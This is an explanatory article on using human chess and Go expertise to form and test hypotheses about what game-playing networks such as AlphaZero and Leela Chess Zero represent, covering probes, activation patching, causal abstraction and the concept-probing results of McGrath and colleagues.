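# Human chess and Go expertise as a source of hypotheses about game-playing networks

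## Chess, Go and the networks that play them

Chess and Go are turn-based board games for two players, who can both see everything on the board. Each game has a large written theory, developed over centuries of play. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes a Dutch collection of chess books with about 10,000 items in 41 languages, the oldest dating from the fifteenth century. Since the late 2010s, neural networks that learned these games by playing against themselves have outplayed every human, at least when paired with a search program. This gives interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, an unusual opportunity to take a detailed human account of a skill, guess from it what a superhuman network represents, and check the guess against the network's inner workings.

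### The games

A chessboard has 64 squares, which players name by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). Each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns, and a piece normally captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square. An attack on the king is called check, and the player whose king is attacked must end the attack on the next move. If no move can do so, it is checkmate and the game is over. A side's other pieces are its material, which players value at roughly one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

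Tactical play relies on short sequences of forcing moves. In a fork, one piece attacks two or more enemy pieces, and the opponent can usually save only one. In a pin, a piece cannot move away without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. A sacrifice gives up material in return for an attack or some other gain. Positional play seeks advantages that last longer but are slower to show, such as a safer king or more squares for the pieces to move to, which players call mobility.

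*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle that White wins by sacrificing a knight. White moves the knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The best sequence of moves for both sides is called the principal variation, and the square a piece moves to is called its target square. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move (many chess players would call it a half-move or ply), so White's two moves are the 1st and 3rd, with target squares g6 and h4.

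Go has simpler rules and a bigger board, usually a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The players place black and white stones on the intersections, and a stone never moves afterwards. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In a ladder, one player keeps cutting a fleeing group back to a single liberty. The chase can run from one corner to the other, so one distant stone may decide whether the group escapes.

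### Recognising and calculating

Strong players say they do two things at the board. They recognise features of the position, seeing at a glance that a king is weak or that a certain kind of sacrifice might work. They also calculate, following a line of play in their heads through moves and replies and judging the position at its end. Chess players call the moves that seem worth calculating "candidate moves". Psychologists have long asked how much each activity contributes to skill.

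Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and international chess player, ran the classic experiments between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as if in a tournament, thinking aloud. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. On one position he compared five grandmasters with five experts, strong players but well below grandmaster level. The grandmasters' deepest lines averaged 6.8 moves, and the experts' averaged 6.6. The grandmasters mentioned an average of 35.0 possible moves, and the experts 30.8. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while all five experts missed the win. De Groot concluded that a master sees almost at once what a position is about, and so calculates more relevant lines, though not necessarily longer ones.

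Ten players and one position are too few to rule out a moderate difference in depth, and later experiments found one. In one experiment, depth grew by about half a move for every 200 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) put weak players at roughly 500 on such scales and the strongest humans at 3,000. On very complex positions, stronger and weaker players differed greatly in how much they calculated. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) repeated the thinking-aloud task with 22 players and two positions. Its grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but it still concluded that the findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Recognition probably explains much of the difference between a master and a good amateur. But how much a player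 calculates depends heavily on the position, and the same caution applies when choosing positions to test a network.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally better memory therefore could not explain the master's advantage on real positions.

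Chase and Simon proposed that the master stores familiar configurations of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than single pieces. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between placements as the boundary between two chunks. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, standard castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of the same colour.

One master is limited evidence for these claims. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later paper with new experiments, confirmed the two-second border and found substantially larger chunks in its masters than in the 1973 master. The result for random boards has held up less well, since pooled data from many experiments show that strong players keep some advantage there too.

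### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the chess version in detail and write the network as a function:

(p, v) = f(z)

Here z is the position in numerical form. The outputs are the policy p, a probability for each possible move, and the value v, an estimate of the game's result from that position.

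The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree. It favours moves that have led to good values so far and moves to which the policy gives a high probability, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update the averages for every move along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. Moves that looked more promising received more visits, and AlphaZero chose its move based on the visit counts.

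It helps at first to think of the policy as a human player's candidate moves, the value as judgement at a glance, and the search as calculation, but the proportions are very different in humans. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned about 35 moves in ten minutes of thought.

Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nearly random. AlphaZero plays against itself, with some randomness added to its choices so that the games differ, and keeps the most recent million positions. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy moves closer to what the search chose in those positions and its value closer to how the games ended. The search plays slightly better than the network alone, so the network always has a better player to imitate, and the search improves as the network does. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, training lasted a million steps of 4,096 positions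 each. After every 1,000 steps, a newer network took over the self-play and the researchers saved a copy, or checkpoint, which later let them investigate when a piece of knowledge appeared during training.

AlphaZero achieved its superhuman results by combining a neural network with search. The network alone is weaker but still strong, as results from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, suggest. Jenner and colleagues report that a program using only a Leela network's policy, without search, reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. They place that clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Most research on what these systems know studies the network without the search.

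### Inside the two networks

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The numbers it computes for a given position are called its activations.

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. One grid marks the squares that hold the player's own knights, another the opponent's pawns, and so on, for the current position and the seven before it, together with facts such as the right to castle. The stack then passes through 20 blocks. Each of them puts out 256 numbers for every square, 8 x 8 x 256 or 16,384 activations in all, and from the second block on the rule has the form

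new activations = ReLU(old activations + g(old activations))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function g consists mainly of two convolutions, operations that compute new numbers for a square from that square and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels only a short distance in one block, and a fact that involves both ends of the board takes several blocks to assemble. Since each block adds to the old activations instead of starting afresh, information can also persist from block to block. After the last one, two small output networks, the policy head and the value head, compute p and v.

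The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and keeps a separate set of activations for each. The Leela network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, with 768 activations per square after every layer. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

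Attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. With 64 squares, that makes 4,096 weights per head, and with 24 heads in each layer, the network computes about 1.5 million weights across all its layers for a single position. Information can pass between any two squares in one layer, so distance matters much less than in AlphaZero. The score for a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

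Two facts about this network's training matter for later results. First, the Leela project trained it on search results from an earlier model, not on its own games. As with AlphaZero, the policy learned to predict what a search would prefer, but here the search used a different network. Second, Jenner and colleagues gave the network some extra training so that it needs only the current position. The original took in the last eight positions, so altering a position to see what changed also meant supplying a plausible history. The adjusted version plays as well as the original.

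Newer Leela networks are stronger. The design that Monroe and colleagues describe also treats each square as a token, and it added more than 100 Elo points to the full engine. Leela won three online tournaments with networks of this design. Stockfish, which most people consider the strongest engine, played in all three, and Leela beat it in the final of one. It is an open question whether findings about the older network also hold for the newer ones.

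### Human concepts without human games

Researchers had found recognisable concepts inside neural networks before anyone looked for them in AlphaZero. Some image classifiers contain single neurons that respond to mountain tops or to snow. But people had chosen the labels for those networks, so the human concepts may have come from the training data. McGrath and colleagues picked AlphaZero because it never saw a human game, which rules out that explanation. It also plays better than any human, whereas the earlier networks did not outperform people at their tasks. If AlphaZero still contains a concept from chess books, the most likely reason is that the concept is useful for winning.

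The test is imperfect because people designed the inputs. AlphaZero receives each type of piece on a separate grid. The Leela network receives more help, because each square comes with a list of the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. Finding that Leela represents how a knight moves would therefore tell us little. The test is stronger for ideas that nobody wrote into the input, such as pins or king safety.

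### Probes and interventions

To look for a concept inside a network, researchers first need to define it as a function that gives every position a number, or a yes or no. They can then train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If such a probe predicts well on positions not used in training, the activations carry information about the concept in an easily readable form. McGrath and colleagues note that this establishes only a correlation. The network may never use the information, or the probe may be picking up a confounder, something that tends to accompany the concept.

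An intervention changes a network's activations while it processes a position, to see whether the output changes too. In an ablation, the researcher sets a component's output or an attention weight to zero. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a different position, often a slightly altered copy called a corrupted position. For the knight sacrifice on g6, one could patch the activations on one square in one layer and measure how far the probability of the sacrifice falls. A steep fall means that the choice of move depended on information stored on that square, but identifying that information takes further tests.

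## Turning what experts know into testable hypotheses

Chess teachers tell pupils to bring the king to safety before attacking and to consider the opponent's reply before moving. Such advice is too loose to test on a network. To test it, a researcher has to specify which quantity the network would compute, where in the activations it might be found, how altering those activations should change the chosen move or the value, and what result would count against the idea. Expertise supplies hypotheses about features, procedures and priorities, and each needs a somewhat different test.

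### Features, procedures and priorities

A feature is a property of the position, such as mobility. Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, scores mobility by how many squares the pieces attack. The high-level variable, meaning the quantity in the expert's account, can then be one side's score minus the other's. In AlphaZero it would probably sit in a middle or late block, spread over many squares, because mobility depends on the whole board and information travels only a short distance per block. If the network uses mobility, replacing those activations with ones from a position where that side has a greater mobility advantage should raise the value for that side. If a probe predicts mobility no better from any block's activations than from the raw input, the network probably does not compute it, at least not in a form that a simple probe can find. If the probe succeeds but altering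 the activations changes neither the move probabilities nor the value, the network may hold the information without using it.

It is hard to change one feature of a position without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from check, where moving the queen to save it from capture also puts the king in check. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and what it computes afterwards may make no sense. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed AlphaZero's activations towards a concept vector, a direction that stands for a strategic theme, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The gain was larger for vectors that had been better at detecting their theme in new positions. However, the solutions are also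 simply good moves, so the gain alone does not show that the edit strengthened only the theme.

A procedure is a series of steps, such as "I go there, they have to take, then I mate." It needs a variable for each future move and one for the result. The connections between these variables matter as much as the variables themselves, because the judgement of the last move has to affect the choice of the first. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela represents future moves on the squares where the pieces start or land, since it scores the present move from those two squares alone. If so, disturbing the activations on the 3rd move's target square should make the 1st move less likely. If disturbing other squares had at least as large an effect, that would count against the guess, although the network could still be looking ahead and storing the moves elsewhere.

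A priority concerns how the network trades one feature against another, such as whether it weighs king safety above attack. It can be expressed as a weight, which is how much extra attack makes up for a given loss of safety. This weight would sit mainly in the parameters that turn activations into a move and a value, so it is harder to locate than mobility. One test is to patch in activations for a less safe king and a stronger attack at the same time. If the value rises even when the extra attack is small, the network does not put king safety first. Both features need units, perhaps one standard deviation across a set of real games, because "king safety matters more than attack" means little without specifying how much of each is being compared.

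Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's priorities differ from human ones. Chess players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety in the opening. AlphaZero often seemed to put space and active pieces ahead of king safety and material. In one position where it was a pawn down, it advanced the pawns in front of its own king instead of trying to win the pawn back. The moves alone are not enough to confirm this conjecture. AlphaZero may weigh king safety as heavily as a grandmaster does but rate this particular king as safe. It also used search to choose its moves, so it may have calculated that no attack was coming.

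### When an algorithm describes a network

Understanding a network's move takes a hypothesis, even though every parameter and activation is open to inspection, because a list of millions of multiplications does not help anyone see why the knight went to g6. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm, built from ideas people understand, faithfully describes those details. They warn against "just-so" stories, explanations unrelated to what happens inside the model. Their theory, causal abstraction, gives a way to check. An algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activations in the network have matching effects.

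The usual change is an interchange intervention, which gives one part of a model the value it would have had on a different input. For chess, the test would run as follows:

1. Write the expert's account as an algorithm, with a rule that computes each variable from the earlier ones.
2. Match each variable with some of the network's activations. This matching is called the alignment.
3. Choose two positions, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has in the source, and note which move comes out.
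4. Run the network on the base, and patch in the matching activations from the source.
5. Check whether the network now prefers the move that the algorithm predicted.

The network puts out probabilities and the algorithm a single move, so the two need a common form. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) suggests taking the output with the highest probability. In the strict definition, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) sets out, the effects must match for every input and every intervention. Nobody can run every chess position, so in practice researchers report a share:

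interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tried

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) use this measure. It can mislead if most swaps leave the best move unchanged, because an algorithm that always predicts "no change" would then score well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by focusing on pairs of inputs where the swap changes the output.

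The alignment needs as much care. A concept rarely has its own separate set of activations, so *Interpretability at Scale* matches each variable in the algorithm with a group of directions in activation space. More generally, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an abstraction map, a function that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. A very flexible map could do much of the computing itself and make a poor algorithm appear to match the network. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple so that they would find structure in AlphaZero rather than relationships computed by the probes.

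### The knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues' puzzle from the previous section is a good test case. Its solution is a knight sacrifice on g6, a forced pawn capture and rook mate on h4. In their corrupted position, a small change on h6 turns Leela away from the sacrifice. Suppose the change works by stopping the rook's move from being mate.

A look-ahead account of the choice could use two variables:

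- *mate*: would the rook's move to h4 be checkmate after the pawn has taken on g6?
- *wins*: does the knight move win? It does if Black has to take and *mate* is true.

The algorithm moves the knight to g6 if *wins* is true and plays another move otherwise. If Jenner and colleagues' guess is right, the network would store the variable *mate* at square h4 in the middle layers and *wins* at g6 in the late layers.

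A feature account could use a single variable, *pattern*, for whether the current arrangement of pieces usually makes this sacrifice good. The pattern might include a knight that can reach g6 and a king with few defenders. It must also include something about h6, or the network would not have responded to the change. On this account, the network never computes the position after the capture, and h4 has no special role.

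| Swap | Feature account predicts | Look-ahead account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| h6, early layer, from corrupted to original position | Sacrifice less likely | Sacrifice less likely |
| h4, middle layer, from corrupted to original position | No more effect than on other squares | Sacrifice much less likely |
| g6, late layer, from corrupted to original position | Sacrifice less likely | Sacrifice less likely |
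| h4, middle layer, from original to corrupted position | Network still avoids the sacrifice | Network plays the sacrifice, although it no longer works |

The swap on h4 is the one that can help decide between the accounts, because swaps on h6 and g6 should have an effect under either. The two inputs differ only on h6, so everything depends on that square at first, and the score for the knight move depends on g6 however the network arrived at it. In this puzzle, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect on h6 in an early layer, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late ones, as the look-ahead account predicts.

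They patched from the corrupted position into the original and measured how much less likely the right move became. Many kinds of damage can have that effect. The swap in the last row would be a stricter test, because the network would have to make the one particular mistake the algorithm predicted.

The feature account could still explain an effect at h4. If the rook can already reach h4 on the present board, the network might store that fact on h4 as part of the pattern, and disturbing it would make the sacrifice less likely without any look-ahead. A researcher could test this with pairs of positions where the rook can reach h4 in both and only the outcome after the capture differs. The puzzle also cannot show whether Leela represents Black's reply separately, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6, so an effect there could belong to either move.

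### Whose judgement a label carries

To test a feature on thousands of positions, researchers need labels marking where it is present. The main sources of these labels record quite different things.

| Source | What it records | Whose judgement it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's evaluation | A score for one aspect of the position | The engine's programmers |
| Hand-written detectors | Whether a fixed rule holds, or a count | The people who chose and wrote the rule |
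| Strategic Test Suite | A strategic theme and the moves that solve the puzzle | The compilers |
| Lichess puzzles | A winning line, along with theme tags | Little in the case of a forced mate, more in the tags |
| Written commentary | What someone thought worth mentioning | The commentator |

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8. The concepts cover 13 aspects of a position, such as material, mobility, king safety and space, with separate versions for each side and for the middle game and endgame. King safety alone combines the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king, the pawns around it and several penalties. McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 because people had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. They accept that the choice is arbitrary, since other engines, other versions of Stockfish and any grandmaster would give different scores.

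These scores also reflect how Stockfish divides work between its search and its evaluation function. Stockfish searches further in the middle of an exchange, so its evaluation function does not need to detect that a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for that. A disagreement between the evaluation function and the network in such a position is little evidence about their understanding of chess.

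Turning a score into a yes-or-no label also requires choosing a cutoff. Schut and colleagues counted a Stockfish concept as present in the 5% of positions with the highest scores and absent in the rest. Under that rule, a position is labelled as lacking king safety even if its king is safer than in 94% of positions.

The hardest scores to interpret are composites such as "threats". This one covers pieces that the opponent can take for free, pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable, and several other dangers. In simplified form:

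threats = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

Each f is a fact about the board, and each w is its weight in Stockfish's evaluation. If a probe predicts the total badly, McGrath and colleagues point out, the network may have missed the threats or may weight them differently. But a linear probe is fitted with its own weights, so if it could read every f separately, it could apply Stockfish's weights and recover the total. The second explanation should therefore hold only if the network has already combined the facts into its own total, or if the penalty that keeps the probe simple stops it from using them all. It is therefore better to test for each fact separately before testing for the total.

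Hand-written detectors can turn expert concepts into testable hypotheses. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 of them, and most check something that two players could agree on by looking at the board. One checks whether a side can capture the enemy queen, and another checks whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if allowed to move out of turn. Even these rules involve choices. The knight-fork detector requires an unpinned knight to attack two pieces worth more than itself, but it does not check whether the opponent can capture the knight, which a player would check first. A few detectors record whether the next move in the game was a capture on a certain square, so their labels depend on the human player's choice.

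The Strategic Test Suite is a set of chess puzzles that people sorted by strategic idea, such as knight outposts, open files or undermining. Schut and colleagues used 100 positions from each of 14 themes and left out one other theme because of irregular formatting. The puzzles come closer to what a chess teacher means by strategy than an engine score does, but a good move often serves several ideas at once, and each position has only one label. To find a concept vector for a theme, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation with a clearly worse one. A vector that only tracked which side was doing better might distinguish the two continuations for all 14 themes.

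Lichess puzzles have a firmer basis because each has a single winning first move and comes with its principal variation. When that line ends in checkmate, the result is indisputable. Jenner and colleagues built their tests on these moves. The theme tags that Lichess adds, such as "fork" or "sacrifice", are less precise because each applies to a whole puzzle and does not identify the relevant move or square. Anyone using the tags as labels should check a sample by hand.

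Commentary has the richest vocabulary, and researchers have used it as a source of labels in Go. It covers ideas that nobody has written a detector for, but it is patchy. If a commentator does not mention a weak king, the king may be safe, or the weakness may have been too obvious to mention. Commentators also think about the human opponent. One of the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study criticised an AlphaZero move that forced a draw, because other moves also led to a draw but gave the opponent chances to make a mistake. These "practical chances" matter in human chess, but AlphaZero trained only against itself and had no obvious reason to learn them, so it would not be surprising if a probe failed to find them.

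### Seeing only what has a name

With so many concepts available, an analyst can easily find familiar ones and overlook everything else. Schut and colleagues describe human and machine knowledge as two sets that partly overlap, and argue that most interpretability research looks only at the overlap. Even when people noticed something unusual in AlphaZero's games, such as its habit of advancing pawns at the edge of the board, they described it in terms they already had. McGrath and colleagues call their list of more than 200 concepts a starting point that falls far short of what chess players know. It would cover even less of what AlphaZero might know that people do not.

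Analysts can also give a familiar name to the wrong thing. If a mobility probe detects a confounder instead, the analyst will still report that AlphaZero represents mobility. Schut and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to explain concepts they had extracted from AlphaZero without labels. They linked two concepts when the presence of one helped to predict the other, which produced 29% of all possible links. The links are somewhat informative, because a weaker version of AlphaZero that had learned one concept then did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. But there are so many links that almost any new concept will be linked to a familiar one, and analysts may be tempted to treat the familiar concept's name as an explanation.

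Positions where a probe fails can help analysts correct a hypothesis, and McGrath and colleagues suggest looking at what those positions have in common. For example, if a mobility probe worked in open positions but failed whenever pawns blocked the centre, the network might be tracking something narrower than mobility. The analyst could then rewrite the definition and test it again.

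## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues posted their study of AlphaZero in November 2021 and published it in a journal a year later. For each of the 93 Stockfish concepts and the 116 they had coded themselves, they tested whether a simple probe could predict the concept from AlphaZero's activations, and if so, in which blocks and from what point in training.

### Positions, probes and scores

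"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses positions from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. The researchers computed the value of each concept and AlphaZero's activations for every position, then removed duplicates. For concepts with a numerical score, they drew 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to tune them and 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, they took equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some of these concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

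Balancing the positions prevents a probe from scoring well by always predicting that a concept is absent, but it also makes rare concepts look easier to detect than they would be in a real game. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, both when the concept is present and when it is absent. If the concept occurs in 1% of positions in ordinary play, only about one in twelve of the probe's positive predictions would be correct.

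The probes use a weighted sum of a block's activations:

g(z_d) = w · z_d + b  (numerical concepts)

g(z_d) = σ(w · z_d + b)  (yes-or-no concepts)

Here z_d stands for the 16,384 activations after block d, w for the weights and b for a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of a "yes". Training leaves AlphaZero unchanged and looks for the weights that minimise

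average of (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where c(z₀) is the concept's true value in the position z₀. The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so that the probe relies on relatively few activations. McGrath and colleagues chose its strength, λ, by checking which value gave the best predictions on positions outside the training set.

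They scored numerical concepts by r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A probe that always guessed the average scored 0, and a perfect one scored 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the score was 2 × accuracy − 1, so random guessing also gives 0 and 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. They tested 209 concepts on 20 blocks and the raw input, which they count as layer 0, so each checkpoint required 4,389 probes. For each concept, they show the results in a grid they call a "what–when–where plot", with training steps along one side, layers along the other and the probe's score in each cell.

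### What the controls rule out

The raw input already determines every concept that depends only on the position, so the network can't add information about it. The network can, however, put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. Suppose a white knight on f3 attacks a black queen on e5. A linear probe on the raw input can give one weight to a knight on f3 and another to a queen on e5, but it can't respond only when both are there. Once the network has an activation for "attacked queen on e5", a single weight is enough. A rise in the probe's score from one layer to the next therefore means the concept has become easier to read.

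The grids contain two controls. Layer 0 shows how well the same kind of probe does on the raw input, and training step 0 shows how well it does on a network with random parameters. The second control matters because even a random network computes many new combinations of its inputs, some of which may help the probe. For many concepts, both scores were low, so the higher scores at later layers and training steps came from what AlphaZero had learned.

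As a further control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random targets, and these probes scored zero everywhere. No probe can predict random labels on new positions, so a higher score would have revealed an error, such as test positions leaking into the training set. This control cannot show whether a probe detects the intended concept or a confounder, such as which side is winning.

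### How the scores change with depth and training

Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, became one of the concepts the probes recovered well. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations after ten blocks accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in this score (r² > 0.75), although AlphaZero had never received a Stockfish evaluation.

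Many other concepts were hard to predict anywhere in the network until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. From then on, their scores rose quickly across the first blocks and usually levelled off at around the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that AlphaZero finishes computing these concepts fairly early, and that the later blocks select a move or compute things outside their list. They also searched the activations for patterns without using labels and could not explain most of those they found in the later blocks, which fits this view. But the levelling off shows only where the computation stops, not what the network does with the result. Each block adds to the activations it receives, so a concept that AlphaZero computes in block 8 will usually still be readable in block 20, whether or not anything uses it.

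One concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn, became steadily more predictable through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero does some one-step planning. It is fairly weak evidence of look-ahead, because a mate threat is also a fact about the present board. The network could recognise common mating patterns without representing the mating move or the position after it. Whether a threat is real depends on the attacking pieces, the defenders and the king's escape squares, which may be far apart. Information travels only a short distance in each AlphaZero block, so predictability should rise slowly whether or not the network looks ahead.

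Other concepts became harder to predict. The scores for Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms peaked early and then fell. Imbalance gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, notably a pair of bishops. Threats also became less predictable late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, even Stockfish's material score became less predictable from the later blocks.

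One explanation is that AlphaZero uses these quantities as intermediate results and then discards them. Some evidence supports this for imbalance, which had almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value from six Stockfish concepts. The explanation is much less plausible for material, which predicted the value well.

The network may instead have kept the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) give an example in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They trained a small network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. By the end, it reconstructed positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the board. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became less accurate at detecting from those 32 numbers whether White had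 a queen. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend more closely.

AlphaZero's blocks output far more than 32 numbers, so the problem is probably milder there. But its value head applies a non-linear step before its final weighted sum, so it could still use information that a linear probe misses.

### Why some pawn concepts never appeared

The probes did not recover several of the pawn concepts at any depth or stage of training. Pawn structure is a large part of what chess books teach, so this could be an interesting difference between AlphaZero and human players, or it could be a side effect of the penalty on the probe's weights.

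Suppose, hypothetically, that AlphaZero marks each isolated pawn, meaning a pawn with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring column, with an activation of 1 on the pawn's own square. To count the isolated pawns, the probe needs a weight of 1 for each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, which gives a penalty of 48λ. If the network stored the total in a single activation, the penalty for the same prediction would be only λ. The 48λ penalty will cause training to shrink the weights or set some to zero, which will make the predictions less accurate.

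AlphaZero quite likely uses the spread-out form, because its convolutions apply the same small calculation at every square and the network may not need to add up the results in one place. A low score from a sparse probe is therefore weaker evidence against a concept that involves the whole board than against one that depends on a few squares. One could check for the spread-out form by averaging each of the 256 numbers over the board before fitting the probe. The probe would then need only one weight to recover a count of isolated pawns.

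### The queen in the largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst 0.05% of predictions from the probe for Stockfish's total score, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. They used the probe at block 10 after a million training steps, where it was most accurate. In 12 of these positions, the probe scored the position higher for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

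When Black's queen has just captured White's and White is about to recapture, Stockfish's evaluation function counts Black as a queen ahead, but any player would say that material is about to be level. McGrath and colleagues trained the probe to reproduce Stockfish's score, yet its estimate in such positions was closer to the player's judgement.

They attribute this to the difference in search described in the previous section. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave the recapture to the search, but AlphaZero's network has to predict it. The two evaluations serve different purposes, so the difference between them is not an error in either.

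A pattern in the probe's errors can be more informative than its overall score. If the probe were only imprecise, its worst errors should come from a mixture of positions. When those positions all share something that the human function leaves out, the network may be computing a slightly different quantity from the one the researcher named, here perhaps "the score once the exchange is over". A coincidence is very unlikely. Even if White could take Black's queen in one position out of ten, the chance of finding this in all 12 would be one in a trillion.

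However, the probe might have produced the same 12 outliers even if AlphaZero did not anticipate anything. A penalty on the weights tends to pull predictions towards the average, so large errors are most likely where Stockfish's score is extreme. In human games, many of the positions where Black is a queen ahead will be ones where White is about to recapture, because players who are really a queen down usually resign.

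To tell these explanations apart, one could compare positions with equally extreme Stockfish scores, some where Black will keep the extra queen and others where White can take it back. If the network anticipates the recapture, the probe should favour White too much mainly in the second group. If the penalty is responsible, the errors should be about the same size in both groups.

### Small boards

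Few research groups can afford to train an AlphaZero. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained much smaller networks by self-play, one on a 4 by 5 board and one on a 6 by 6 board. The smaller network needed 25,000 games, compared with an estimated 44 million for AlphaZero. The researchers used the same kind of probe to look for four yes-or-no concepts, using 500,000 positions per concept from the networks' own games.

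On the 4 by 5 board, the probes could soon detect whether the network was ahead in material. They could detect a threat to the opponent's queen after roughly 30 of the 100 rounds of training, and a threat of checkmate after about 50. Surprisingly, they could only weakly detect whether the king was in check, even at the end of training. By then the network drew almost all its games, which Hammersborg and Strümke confirmed is the correct result on that board by searching the full game tree. Check is one of the first things beginners learn, but a network can apparently play very well without representing it in a form that a linear probe can easily read. The 6 by 6 network did develop a clearer representation of check, as AlphaZero had.

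In the 6 by 6 network, the probes could detect a material advantage and a mate threat before any training. McGrath and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network matters because anyone who had looked only at the trained network would have attributed both results to training.

The method works best when someone can write the concept as code. Hammersborg and Strümke mention that this could be difficult in larger problems, and the Alignment Forum post *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* raises the same worry about fields whose concepts are less clear-cut than those of chess.

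### Stockfish's own network

Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network called NNUE to evaluate positions. Unlike AlphaZero's network, it produces an evaluation but no policy. Version 14.1 still contained a hand-written evaluation function, so researchers could compare the two within the same engine. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network's input and first hidden layer for the concepts in the hand-written function.

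All the concepts were easier to predict after the first layer than from the input. The score for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation in endgames known to be hard to win, rose more than fourfold. The score for space hardly changed. King safety and threats generally matched the network poorly.

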